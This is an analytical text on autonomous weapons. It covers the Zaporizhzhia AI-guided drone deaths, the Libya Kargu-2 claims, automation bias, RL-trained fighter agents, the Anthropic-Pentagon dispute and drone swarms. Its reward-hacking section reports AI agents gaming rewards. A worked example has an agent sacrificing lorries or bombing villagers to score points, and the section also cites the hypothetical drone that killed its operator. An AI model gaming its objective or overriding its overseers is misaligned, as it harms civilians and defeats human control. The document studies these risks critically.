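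This gain does not require a drone that picks its own targets, because the drone only has to keep tracking the last target. The case for letting it search for targets is stronger when the link fails long before the drone reaches any target, or when the target moves. An autonomous drone also needs no pilot, and pilots have become prime targets in Ukraine, according to Kramer (2026) in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, a report for The New York Times.

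Armies can also resist jamming by using drones that trail a fibre-optic cable. Radio interference cannot disrupt the signal in the cable, so the pilot keeps both video and control. But the cable limits the drone's range and can snag or break.

A drone without a radio link can also strike without warning, because many drone detectors work by picking up radio signals. Zakharchenko (2026), in *AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia*, reported on 3 July that Russia's new AI-enabled Molniya drones might evade such detectors. Three days later, one of these drones apparently killed three people in Zaporizhzhia.

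### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Molniya, a small Russian drone that resembles a model aeroplane, flew towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, hit a wall and exploded. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48. Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and forensic investigators told Kramer that an experimental AI system had guided the drone.

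They think Russian operators programmed the drone to fly to that station. On the way, its computer compared the ground with stored images to stay on course. Near the station, the software was supposed to find the exact target by looking for objects it had learned to recognise, most likely propane tanks. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), the drone failed to get round a nearby building and exploded before it reached the tanks.

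#### What the evidence supports

Meduza's *NYT* (2026) lists the evidence. The Molniya drones that investigators recovered in the city had cameras but no antennas. The drone that killed the three people flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. The drones contained Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputers with unencrypted data, so investigators could read the terrain images and the code. Ukrainian officials say the code showed which types of target the drone could recognise and attack.

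The missing antennas and radio silence are strong evidence that nobody was piloting the drone by radio. They do not show that the drone selected a target, because a drone flying to fixed coordinates would not need an antenna either. The camera, terrain images and minicomputer could have been used only for navigation. Only the target-recognition code indicates that the drone could pick out a propane tank rather than just fly to a point on a map, and the public knows about this code only from the officials' description.

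It is also uncertain how much of the evidence comes from the drone that killed the three people. Officials say they examined debris from that attack and others. They showed reporters two drones that had not exploded, and Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the modules inside were Jetson Orins. But Meduza points out that the wreckage of the fatal drone does not appear in the Times article. Russia has not publicly acknowledged the incident, according to Gizmodo's *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians*. The fatal drone still most likely belonged to the same batch and worked the same way, since it struck the same city during the same campaign and was equally silent.

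Even if the officials are right about the drone's design, nobody has shown that it had selected a tank before it hit the wall. The deaths may have resulted from poor navigation rather than a recognition error. If the software had worked perfectly, the drone would have blown up propane tanks at a petrol station in a city, which could have killed more people. A petrol station is normally a civilian object, so the main wrong was probably the target people chose before launch.

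A pilot with a live picture might have steered round the building or turned away after seeing three people, though a pilot ordered to hit a petrol station might have done neither. The lack of oversight removed a chance to prevent the deaths, but the evidence does not show how large that chance was.

Kramer calls the drone fully autonomous because no person made the final selection. That is reasonable, but the operators reportedly chose one station, which is much narrower than letting a drone search a city for propane tanks. If the tanks at that station count as a "specific target group", the drone might even be semi-autonomous under the American directive.

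#### Whether it was the first

Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, told Kramer that this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with self-targeting AI killing civilians. However, OECD's *Russian AI Drone V2U Autonomously Attacks Civilians in Ukraine* (2025), an entry in an AI incident database, cites an earlier Ukrainian news report that V2U drones without a communication link had attacked crowds at a market. The database classifies press reports without investigating them, so the Zaporizhzhia case is better documented, but it may not be the first. The test near Bakhmut had reportedly killed soldiers about two years earlier.

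Ukraine says Russia had been testing such drones in Zaporizhzhia since May. Local air-defence officials told Kramer that the targets included petrol pumps, propane tanks and military recruitment centres, but said they did not know why Russia had chosen them. In occupied Crimea, Ukraine has run its own tests of drones that select targets independently, according to its former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov. Meduza says no deaths from those tests have been reported.

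### The UN panel's account of Libya

Five years before the Zaporizhzhia strike, a few sentences in a report by the UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021) led to headlines about the first killings by autonomous robots. The panel, which investigates breaches of the arms embargo, described an offensive that Libya's internationally recognised government began in March 2020 against forces loyal to Khalifa Haftar. The panel said that drones or "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" then hunted down Haftar's supply convoys and retreating troops. The Kargu-2 is a Turkish quadcopter that dives onto its target and explodes. The panel wrote that the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity", which it called a "fire, forget and find" capability.

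This is a claim about how someone had programmed the weapons, so it goes further than repeating the manufacturer's marketing. But the panel does not say that any particular Kargu-2 attacked without a data link to its operator. Its sentence about the hunted convoys covers ordinary remotely piloted drones, the Kargu-2 and other loitering munitions together, and the panel does not identify which weapon hit which target. Its account of the offensive gives no date, place or death toll for a Kargu-2 attack.

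Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* reproduces a 2021 article from The Verge in which experts disagreed about how to read the passage. The analyst Zachary Kallenborn thought it "heavily implies" that machine learning selected targets. Jack McDonald of King's College London accepted that the Kargu-2 could operate autonomously but said that "we don't necessarily know if it was". He also noted that the same fighting involved howitzers and long-range missiles, so it would be hard to attribute casualties to one weapon.

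The Verge wrote that Haftar's forces "suffered significant casualties" in the attacks. In the panel's text, those words appear to refer to losses of their Pantsir air-defence systems, which makes the passage even weaker evidence that autonomous drones killed people. Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) also notes that the panel does not say for certain that the drones killed anyone.

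The manufacturer and a Turkish defence official denied the claim. Özgür Güleryüz, chief executive of the manufacturer, STM, said that an operator has to press a button, The EurAsian Times reported. In TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*, the defence official İsmail Demir says that autonomous attacks are technically possible but that people control the drone's navigation and that Turkey never engages a target it has not fully identified. Both men had reasons to deny the claim, since STM wanted to sell the drone and the panel had listed its transfer to Libya as a Turkish breach of the embargo. Demir was also describing how the Turkish armed forces operate, and Libyan crews may have worked differently.

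An autonomous attack in Libya is therefore possible but unproven. The public evidence is weaker than for Zaporizhzhia, where investigators had wreckage and code. Kallenborn observed that a Kargu-2 looks the same whether a person or a program selects its target. Without flight logs or a recovered drone, a witness on the ground could not have known which had selected the target.

### Supervisors who trusted the machine

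Oversight can fail even when the link works and a person has the authority to stop the weapon. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American crews supervised Patriot air-defence missiles that could detect and classify threats automatically. On 23 March a Patriot shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. On 2 April another shot down an American F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot.

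The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry into the Tornado's loss, published in 2004, found failures in nearly everything that oversight requires. The Patriot's software had classified the descending aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. Its rules for recognising such missiles were very broad and did not reflect the threat from Iraq. The Patriot's crew tried to identify the aircraft electronically but received no reply, probably because the Tornado's transponder had failed. Much of the battery's communications equipment had not arrived, so the crew had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace.

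The crew had about a minute to decide, several times longer than the drone operator had in the example above. The inquiry concluded that the crew had followed its training to react quickly and trust the system. If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

A 2005 review by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, attributed the losses partly to the same problem, that crews had learned to trust a largely automatic system, and partly to the number of friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and with some 60 Patriot units in the area, the radars may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. Even a very small error rate could lead to a few shootdowns. Iraq fired few ballistic missiles by comparison, so most of the objects the Patriots detected were not ones they were meant to shoot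 down.

#### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on machine advice. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, tested it with 80 students performing a simulated flying task. Half had a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. The computer was usually right, but the researchers made it fail a few times. They told the students that the instruments were always correct.

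When the computer failed to point out a problem, the students using it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who faced the same problems without it. When the computer recommended a wrong action that the instruments contradicted, the students using it followed the recommendation about 65% of the time.

The results matter for weapons because an operator who supervises a detector is in much the same position. If the operator of ten drones accepts 65% of the detector's mistakes instead of 10%, the operator still checks 63% of the alerts but stops only 35% of the wrong attacks among them. About 78% of all wrong attacks then go ahead, compared with 43% in the table.

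Students in a laboratory may be less careful than soldiers who could kill someone, but professional experience does not remove automation bias. In a flight-simulator study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), every airline pilot who received a false engine-fire warning shut down the engine, although the engine's other readings were normal.

People sometimes trust machines too little. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from either a person or an AI. Those who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it, those who knew a little relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. Training might help, but a short introductory course could worsen operators' judgement if it gives them confidence without teaching them how the detector fails.

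### Would a human soldier do better?

Some defenders of autonomous weapons accept all this and argue that it supports their case. If people make poor supervisors and poor decisions about whom to shoot, perhaps the machine should not have to wait for them. In a 2013 report, part of which Rešlová reproduces, the UN special rapporteur Christof Heyns describes the argument that an autonomous weapon need not be free of mistakes, but should be compared with the people who would otherwise make the decision, whose conduct is "not always a very high standard".

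The American roboticist Ronald Arkin developed the best-known version of this argument. He proposed an "ethical governor", software that checks each planned attack against the laws of war and blocks any that would break them. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), he also argued that a robot can hold fire when a frightened soldier would shoot, because it does not need to protect itself. He added that a robot does not act out of anger or revenge. He cited a US Army survey of troops in Iraq in which about 10% of soldiers and marines admitted to mistreating civilians or destroying property unnecessarily.

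In *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller argued that critics compare machines with an idealised soldier who does not exist. Some experts whom Kramer describes go further and say future weapons should be required to have AI, because even an imperfect AI can check what it is about to hit, which an artillery shell cannot do.

#### What the comparison leaves open

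Plenty of evidence from the drone war in Ukraine shows that people kill civilians while watching them on video. According to Frontliner's *The drone sees its target* (2026), UN monitors found that short-range drones killed 111 civilians and wounded 710 in July 2026, the most in any month of the full-scale war. Pilots steer many of these drones by video until impact. The Irish Times' *‘It’s total terror’* (2024) describes Russian drones hunting civilians around Kherson, most of them older people who could not run for cover.

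These figures do not show how often a pilot wrongly attacks a civilian, because nobody has published how many civilians the pilots saw and spared. The three deaths in Zaporizhzhia cannot be used to estimate an autonomous drone's error rate either. A fair comparison would require the number of civilians each kind of weapon encountered as well as the number it attacked.

Arkin's argument is also limited when attacks are deliberate. A robot would not fire out of revenge, but its users might choose its target profile for that reason. An ethical governor restrains a weapon only if the army that owns the weapon wants one. In Zaporizhzhia, if the Ukrainian account is right, engineers trained a drone to look for propane tanks at petrol stations, and the software's inability to feel anger would not have protected the people there.

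The argument is stronger for an army that does want to obey the law. But a governor relies on the detector to identify targets, so it will approve an attack on a tractor that the detector has labelled a tank. It also can't recognise that a soldier lying beside a rifle is wounded if the detector can't.

Whether a drone is safer than a shell depends on how armies use each weapon. A drone that can hold fire is safer than a shell aimed at the same lorry. But the drone may be more dangerous if the army sends it to search a town, when it would have fired a shell only at one known position.

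#### A mistaken order in Afghanistan

Ray Ramos, a former US Army Ranger platoon leader, made the kind of human mistake that Arkin had in mind. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) describes a 27-hour firefight in the mountains of Afghanistan in August 2009. About 20 hours in, intercepted radio messages indicated that the enemy was closing on his patrol. His snipers reported enemy movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire, and they hit other American soldiers. One Ranger was shot, and a ricochet nearly blinded another. Ramos reports no deaths.

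Ramos concludes that the decision to kill should stay with people. He accepts that AI might have changed the outcome by combining sensor feeds and flagging contradictions, but he wants it only to inform the commander. He argues that soldiers in close combat have to judge intentions. A child crouching by a road may be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb, and a program that matches patterns cannot understand the difference.

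His own example supports the first part of this conclusion better than the second. Experienced soldiers with good equipment used their judgement and still shot the wrong people. They were wrong about who was at a particular location, and a system that tracked friendly positions might well have caught the mistake. But Ramos also remembers hearing a panicked radio call and knowing at once that something had gone wrong. A weapon out of contact cannot receive a call like that, and could go on attacking friendly troops until it ran out of targets or ammunition.

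Ramos thinks that autonomous weapons may work in simpler settings, such as the open ocean or structured airspace, where there is less to confuse the sensors. The Patriot losses suggest that airspace is not simple when thousands of friendly aircraft are flying through it. Advice from a machine is also less safe than it sounds, because a tired commander may follow bad advice as readily as the students in the flight simulation did. Gaube and colleagues therefore treat oversight in which people and AI together do better than either would alone as the most demanding form.

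An army could test these claims for a particular weapon by showing the same recorded encounters to trained soldiers, to the weapon's software and to soldiers advised by the software. All three would have the same time pressure, and the army would count the wrong attacks and missed targets of each. The recordings would have to include wounded and surrendering soldiers, civilians with tools that look like weapons, and friendly troops in unexpected places. If the weapon did better than the soldiers, that would be some reason to trust it in places similar to those recorded, but not in places unlike them.

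## Weapons that plan their own missions

A drone that hunts tanks along a stretch of front has a list of objects to look for and an area to search. A weapon with full mission autonomy starts with a goal, such as "stop fuel from reaching the enemy tonight", and chooses the targets, the order of attack and the route. It changes its plan if the tankers turn off the road.

Last-mile autonomy leaves the weapon much less to decide. People would choose the tankers, and the weapon would only complete the attack. A weapon given only the goal might instead attack a depot, a rail bridge or a civilian petrol station that the army could use. It might also cut the power to the depot's pumps, and to a hospital in the process. All of these attacks serve the goal, though the officer who set it may have been thinking only of tankers. Better target recognition would not prevent the attack on the petrol station,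 because the weapon would have identified it correctly.

Changes of plan can also make it unclear what a human has chosen to attack. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes a brigade that launches a swarm at a particular tank formation 20 minutes after aerial reconnaissance detected it. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered, and it is unclear whether the brigade's original choice still covers a search for the individual tanks. A weapon that plans its own missions would make such a change routinely, and people might never learn of it.

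Deployment limits still work on a weapon that plans its own missions. A commander can allow attacks only on military tankers, in one area, before midnight, and the weapon has to plan within those limits. Tighter limits bring the weapon closer to last-mile autonomy.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* says that nobody has yet fielded a drone that can take a goal and handle everything on board, from planning the route to carrying out the strike, though Russia's V2U comes closest. The same paper says that Russia is already fielding "fully autonomous systems". Both statements can be true if the V2U can select a target without planning the rest of the mission.

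### Learning from rewards

Helsing and Saab, which have both flown AI-controlled fighters, train their software by reinforcement learning. A program called an agent controls a simulated aircraft. At each moment it receives sensor readings and takes an action, such as turning, climbing or firing. The simulator then works out what happens next and gives the agent a reward, which is simply a number. The total for one run is

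R = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the successive rewards, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes early rewards count a little more than late ones. After many runs, training has adjusted the agent's neural network so that actions that led to high totals become more likely. Nobody has to show the agent a correct manoeuvre. In self-play, copies of the agent fight each other, so the opponent gets better as the agent does.

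This training takes an enormous number of simulated runs. Helsing (2025) says that its agent, Centaur, gains decades of virtual combat experience in as little as 24 hours. According to AIN's *Sweden's Saab Lifts Lid on AI Fighter Agent Development* (2026), a new supercomputer lets Saab simulate a one-hour flight a billion times in the period its older processors took to run it 1,200 times. A billion hours is about 114,000 years of flying, but repeating the simulation does not correct the simulator's mistakes.

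Designers use a reward to tell the agent what they want. If the reward leaves something out, the agent will sacrifice any amount of it for a small gain in something the reward includes. The system then satisfies its instructions in a way that defeats their purpose, which *The AI Risk Spectrum* calls specification gaming, or reward hacking.

### A convoy escort with the wrong reward

Suppose an armed uncrewed aircraft has to protect ten lorries from drones that an enemy truck launches. The designers give the agent 10 points for each drone it shoots down and subtract 100 if the enemy destroys the aircraft. In simulation, the agent finds three plans:

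- **Strike early.** It bombs the truck in open country after two launches and shoots down both drones. The truck has air defences around it, so the agent has a 10% chance of losing the aircraft.
- **Guard the convoy.** It leaves the truck alone and shoots down 16 of the 20 drones that the truck launches. The other four each destroy a lorry.
- **Strike in the village.** It waits until the truck leaves its air defences and stops in a village to reload. By then it has shot down six drones. The bomb kills five villagers.

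The numbers are invented averages, and the last three columns give the score under three versions of the reward.

| Plan | Drones shot down | Chance of losing aircraft | Lorries lost | Civilians killed | First reward | Minus 60 per lorry | Also minus 200 per civilian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strike early | 2 | 10% | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Guard the convoy | 16 | 2% | 4 | 0 | 158 | −82 | −82 |
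| Strike in the village | 6 | 1% | 0 | 5 | 59 | 59 | −941 |

Under the first reward, the highest-scoring plan is to let the enemy keep attacking, because each new drone is worth 10 points, while destroying the truck earns nothing and ends the supply of drones. The escort would give up four lorries for those extra points, which no commander would want.

The designers notice the lost lorries and subtract 60 points for each. This correction is sensible, but it makes the agent choose a plan that kills people by bombing the village. The early strike scores highest only after the designers also subtract 200 points for each civilian killed.

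If the penalty were below 9.8 points per civilian, the village strike would still score highest. Designers therefore have to decide how many points to deduct for each death, although the law's rule of proportionality sets no fixed ratio between civilian deaths and military advantage. They could instead forbid all bombing near houses, which is safer but gives up the flexibility that made a planning weapon attractive. A penalty for killing civilians also affects the plan only if the aircraft detects them. If it misses all five villagers, the village strike still scores 59 points.

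Competent designers would probably catch these faults, because there are only three plans to compare. A real agent can combine actions in far more ways than anyone could list, and an omission may not matter until the agent finds a plan that exploits it.

### Real and imagined cases of reward hacking

Agents in computer games have earned high scores without doing what their designers intended. In 2016, OpenAI researchers trained an agent on a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets along the course. The agent circled in a lagoon and never finished the race, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared. It crashed into other boats and caught fire, but still scored about 20% more than human players on average.

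The best-known military case is hypothetical. In May 2023, Tucker Hamilton, a US Air Force colonel in charge of AI testing, told a conference in London about a simulated drone that earned points for destroying missile sites. The drone supposedly killed its operator, who kept vetoing attacks. After the story spread around the world, Hamilton said he had misspoken and that the Air Force had never run such a simulation, which was only a thought experiment.

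The boat example shows that the training method Helsing and Saab use can produce reward hacking, but not how often a combat agent would do it after engineers had spent months looking for such behaviour. Helsing's and DARPA's announcements of their test flights mention no reward hacking, but an organisation announcing a success has little reason to describe the training runs that went wrong.

### AI agents in fighter aircraft

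The US Air Force flew an AI agent in a mock dogfight in September 2023. The agent controlled the X-62A, an experimental F-16, against an ordinary crewed F-16, with a pilot in the X-62A's cockpit as a failsafe, according to TWZ's *Saab's Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements* (2025).

#### Centaur over the Baltic

Helsing's Centaur fights beyond visual range. At that distance, unlike in a dogfight, pilots rely on radar and fire missiles at opponents they never see. It first flew on a Saab Gripen E, a Swedish fighter, on 28 May 2025. By the third flight, on 3 June, it was ready to face a Gripen D with a human crew.

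TWZ describes engagements that began at different distances, speeds and angles. A radar aircraft gave both sides extra data, and in some runs the testers cut off the command-and-control data to see how Centaur performed without it. Centaur manoeuvred the Gripen by itself and then signalled to the pilot when to fire. The weapons were simulated, and a safety pilot could take back control at any time.

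Wood and colleagues write that the Centaur software reportedly acted "fully autonomously". That describes the flying well, but the pilot received a cue to fire, so Centaur did not carry out the whole attack. The flights had one known opponent, so they did not test whether Centaur could tell an enemy fighter from an airliner, or whether it would choose sensible targets given only a broad goal.

The flights showed that a network trained in simulation can control a real fighter in a difficult kind of combat, and Saab and Helsing achieved this in less than six months. It is harder to judge how well the network fought, because Helsing's announcement gives no tally of wins and losses. Helsing claims "human-level capabilities", and Marcus Wandt, a Saab executive who flew with Centaur, said it was "not a given" that a human pilot would win.

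#### Newer trials

In July 2026, DARPA (2026), the Pentagon's research agency, announced that an AI agent was flying an F-16 from the operational fleet. Engineers had added a kit that lets the pilot switch between human and AI control without changing the jet's core software. A pilot stays in the cockpit to monitor the agent. The next step is combat beyond visual range with several aircraft. James Valpiani, who then ran the programme, said that "many hard questions remain" about how well combat AI performs and how far people can trust it in the confusion of war.

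In autumn 2026, Saab revealed that it had also been flying its own AI agents on the Gripen E for around two years. According to AIN, their tasks included denying an area to the enemy and assessing damage after an attack. Singsit (2026) reports in *Saab tests in-house AI agent in Gripen E beyond-visual-range trials* that one agent controlled the aircraft in long-range combat scenarios. Peter Nilsson, who heads Saab's advanced programmes, says the agents are ready for operational use and that the Swedish forces could adopt them within "months, or single digits of years".

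Nilsson is describing his own department's product. Readiness also depends on the task, since assessing damage is much less dangerous than choosing whom to shoot. The Gripen's design keeps mission software separate from the flight controls, so a faulty agent should not be able to disable them. This separation does not prevent the aircraft from attacking the wrong target.

### Wingmen and the person who leads them

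Air forces mostly want these agents for uncrewed "wingmen", which the US Air Force calls collaborative combat aircraft. A pilot in a crewed fighter would lead several of them, sending one ahead to search and another to attack. According to TWZ, the American plan is to field hundreds and perhaps thousands. The wingmen could take the most dangerous jobs, and losing one would not kill a pilot.

Wood and colleagues warn that the leader's mental workload grows with the number and sophistication of the aircraft, and that faster combat may lead militaries to see the human as a bottleneck. In a simple model, each of n aircraft needs a decision every T seconds and each decision takes the leader t seconds, so decisions take up nt/T of the leader's time. With four aircraft, a decision a minute for each and 10 seconds per decision, that is two thirds, which leaves one third for flying the leader's own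 fighter. With eight aircraft, or with four in combat that moves twice as fast, decisions would take 133% of the leader's time.

An overloaded leader can approve attacks without examining them, let chances to attack pass, or give broader orders. Broader orders are the most tempting option. If the leader replaces "attack that aircraft" with "clear this sector", the wingmen have a goal instead of a specific target, and the formation moves towards full mission autonomy without any change to its software.

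Some weapons need human approval to attack only because their users want it. Anduril, an American defence company, makes the Altius drone, which Just Security describes as able to carry out a whole mission by itself. In a 2023 interview, Anduril's chief executive said an operator still had to approve each attack. An army under pressure could drop such a rule much faster than engineers could develop a new weapon.

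AI can also reduce the leader's workload. Johan Segertoft, who runs Saab's Gripen business, argues that an agent frees "brain power" for the pilot, who remains in command. If an agent flies the leader's own aircraft, the leader has more time to check what the wingmen are about to attack. But an air force could give the leader more wingmen, which would use up that time. A fixed limit on wingmen per leader would prevent this, but formations would be smaller.

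### General-purpose models

Centaur specialises in air combat. General-purpose models, such as Anthropic's Claude and the models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, are trained on large amounts of text and other data and can write programs, summarise reports and draft plans. A military could run one on a weapon's computer, or use one to turn a commander's spoken order into instructions for a group of drones. It could also run the model in a data centre and have it direct many weapons over a network.

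CSIS thinks the software that directs many weapons deserves more attention than the drones it controls. It would count a program as an autonomous weapon if the program combines sensor feeds, assigns targets and orders strikes without an operator's approval, even if each drone only flies where the program sends it. This makes sense because the choice of target is the one that matters to the people under attack.

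Unlike an agent that has learned only from points, a general-purpose model has been trained on a great deal of text about war, law and ordinary life, so an officer would not need to tell it that a petrol station is usually civilian. It may still misread an order or fail to apply something it has learned. In a recording that WBUR (2026) broadcast, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that AI models have "a basic unpredictability" that nobody has solved.

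There is little direct evidence of how Claude or ChatGPT would behave in control of an armed drone. The US military has used Claude for intelligence analysis, simulation and operational planning, which differ from controlling a weapon. GZERO Media (2026) reports that Anthropic applied to use language models in voice-controlled drone swarms, but the application doesn't show how the models would behave. Saab is developing agents that combine reinforcement learning with language models, and AIN reports "excellent results" without figures. Researchers have also let language models choose moves in war games, but those experiments concern government decisions.

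The case against putting such models in weapons therefore rests largely on their mistakes in other work. Those mistakes are a reasonable basis for caution, since a model that sometimes misunderstands an instruction in an office will probably do so at the front as well. But they don't show how often a particular weapon with narrow orders and its own tests would err.

### The 2026 dispute

Reliability became a public issue in February 2026, when Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over a contract. The Pentagon wanted AI companies to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic insisted on exceptions for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

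Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, wrote that such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but that today's leading AI systems were "simply not reliable enough" to power them. He argued that the weapons would endanger American troops as well as civilians, and that the necessary guardrails did not exist. He said that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to make the systems more reliable, but that the Pentagon had not accepted.

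Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, said the military did not want AI weapons "that operate without human involvement" (ClickOrlando, 2026). He also said the Pentagon would not let any company "dictate the terms" of its operational decisions (Salcedo, 2026, *Pentagon's Anthropic Request Is Simple, Common-Sense*). "Human involvement" is a weak condition because a person launches nearly every autonomous weapon, so even a drone that then picks its own victims could meet it.

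Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, argued openly for more autonomy. His main example was Golden Dome, a planned missile shield that would be partly in space. He told Pirate Wires that a human could not see, target and shoot down a hypersonic missile in the 90 seconds available. The argument is strong for missile defence, where the weapon attacks a narrow type of target and few civilians are nearby, but much weaker for drones over a town. It also doesn't show that the shield needs a general-purpose model, since Phalanx has shot at missiles automatically for decades without one.

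Missile defence may not have been the real point of disagreement. In Semafor's *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, people familiar with the administration say that when Michael asked about a missile attack, Amodei answered that the Pentagon should check with Anthropic during the attack. People on Anthropic's side say the company made an offer on missile defence. Michael told Pirate Wires that Anthropic was open to his argument about Golden Dome.

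The two men also meant different things by reliability. Amodei worried that a model would attack when it should not, while Michael feared that it would stop when the military needed it. Fortune (2026) quotes Michael's alarm that the software might go down, or that "some refusal" might leave troops at risk during a fight. Both dangers are real, and reducing one can increase the other, just as a stricter detection threshold prevents some false engagements but misses more tanks. A test could measure both rates for a given weapon. Amodei's statement gives neither rate, and according to The New American's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute Further Exposes Government Push for Autonomous Weapons and AI Surveillance*, Anthropic said in its later lawsuit that it had not tested Claude for this kind of use. The lack of tests is a good reason not to field the model yet, but it also means that nobody knows how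 far short the model falls.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk" on 27 February, and the Pentagon issued the formal notice on 4 March, according to Rosen's *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*. Michael has since said that the military is working out different levels of autonomy for different levels of risk, according to SecurityWeek's *Pentagon's Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*. His position is closer to Amodei's than the dispute suggests, though the two would still disagree about who sets the levels.

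#### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon on 28 February. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists directing autonomous weapons as a red line, but allows the Pentagon to use the AI for "all lawful purposes". The contract bars the Pentagon from using the AI to "independently direct autonomous weapons" where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control.

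The condition at the end of that clause matters because the Pentagon's directive does not ban autonomous weapons. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase that Just Security notes has no agreed definition. Human Rights Watch (2026) believes that a January memo dropped even this requirement, although Just Security still described it as policy months later. OpenAI says that its contract refers to the rules as they stood at signing, so a later change would not loosen it. But a promise to follow those rules still allows any autonomous weapon that they allow.

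OpenAI relies more on a technical barrier. It provides its models only through the cloud, not on drones or other devices, and argues that this rules out fully autonomous weapons. A drone that has lost its link therefore cannot use the models. But the restriction would not by itself prevent a model in a data centre from choosing targets for connected drones, which is the arrangement that worries CSIS. To catch that, OpenAI would have to depend on its monitoring software and its security-cleared staff, who would need to recognise a targeting order among the military's other requests.

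## Swarms, escalation and spread

The drones in a swarm coordinate with one another and can carry on without a central controller. This makes them harder to stop than fifty drones directed by one program in a data centre, where an enemy can end the attack by cutting the link. Swarming also creates risks that a single weapon does not have.

### How a swarm coordinates

*Drone Swarms* (2026), an analysis on the Ukrainian defence site Militarnyi, describes a swarm as drones that exchange information and adapt as a group, for instance by taking over the targets of drones that the enemy has shot down. It classes a hundred drones that fly pre-programmed routes at the same time as only a large salvo.

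One way to coordinate a swarm is to give every drone the same few rules, which refer only to its neighbours. In 1987 the programmer Craig Reynolds simulated a flock of birds with three such rules: keep a distance from your neighbours, match their speed and direction, and stay near the middle of the group. The flock turned together and moved round obstacles without a leader.

An attack swarm also needs a way to divide up targets, which designers can provide with an auction. Each drone that detects a tank calculates how long it would take to reach it and broadcasts that time as a bid. The lowest bidder takes the tank, and the others bid for the next one. If the winner stops transmitting, the remaining drones hold a new auction.

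Drones that follow a shared plan don't need any of this communication. Software works out the whole attack before launch and gives each drone its route, target and time, so "the intelligence remains in the planning", as Militarnyi puts it. The enemy has no messages to jam, but the drones cannot adjust if half of them are lost. To people on the ground, the attack may still look much like a swarm.

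### Why testing one drone is not enough

Testing a single drone may not show how a swarm will behave. Suppose 20 drones fly over a farm lorry, and each has an independent 1% chance of mistaking it for a target. If the swarm attacks anything that at least one drone flags, the chance of an attack on the lorry is 18% (1 − 0.99²⁰). If at least two drones have to flag it, the chance is 1.7%, and if at least three have to, it is about 0.1%. Only the rule for combining the drones' reports differs between these cases, and a test of one drone would not cover that rule.

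Feedback between drones is harder to calculate. Tanks often travel together, so a designer might let each drone lower its detection threshold near an object a neighbour has flagged. Each false detection then makes the next more likely, and the swarm may converge on a lorry that most drones would have ignored on their own.

Testers cannot try every situation. If each of 25 drones can be searching, relaying messages, attacking or returning, the group has 4²⁵ possible combinations of roles, or about a million billion. Wood and colleagues expect strange group behaviour to complicate reviews after a mission. Investigators may have a full log of every drone's messages and still struggle to tell which rule caused a wrong attack.

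### When the swarm splits

Jamming can cut drones off from one another as well as from their operator. Suppose a commander sends ten drones to attack four tanks and allows four attacks in total. Jamming then splits the drones into two groups of five that cannot communicate. Each group's software treats the other five drones as lost and assigns all four tanks to its own members, so the two groups can make eight attacks in total. Drones that find their tanks already destroyed may attack other objects that fit the target profile.

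A split also makes it harder to call off an attack. If each of the ten drones has a 95% chance of receiving the abort command, independently of the others, there is a 60% chance that all ten receive it.

Designers can prevent the double counting by giving each drone a fixed share of the permitted attacks before launch. A drone that loses contact must then either stay within its share or hold fire. But surviving drones could no longer take over the targets of lost ones, and that ability is much of the reason for building a swarm.

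### What armies have fielded

Few of the weapons that journalists call swarms meet Militarnyi's definition. Russia makes thousands of Shahed-type attack drones a month and often launches hundreds at once, mixed with decoys, to overload Ukrainian air defences. According to Militarnyi, the drones generally follow assigned routes, and there is no public evidence that they redistribute targets in flight. Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb, in which 117 small drones attacked bomber bases deep inside Russia on 1 June 2025, wasn't a swarm either; it depended on 18 months of human planning.

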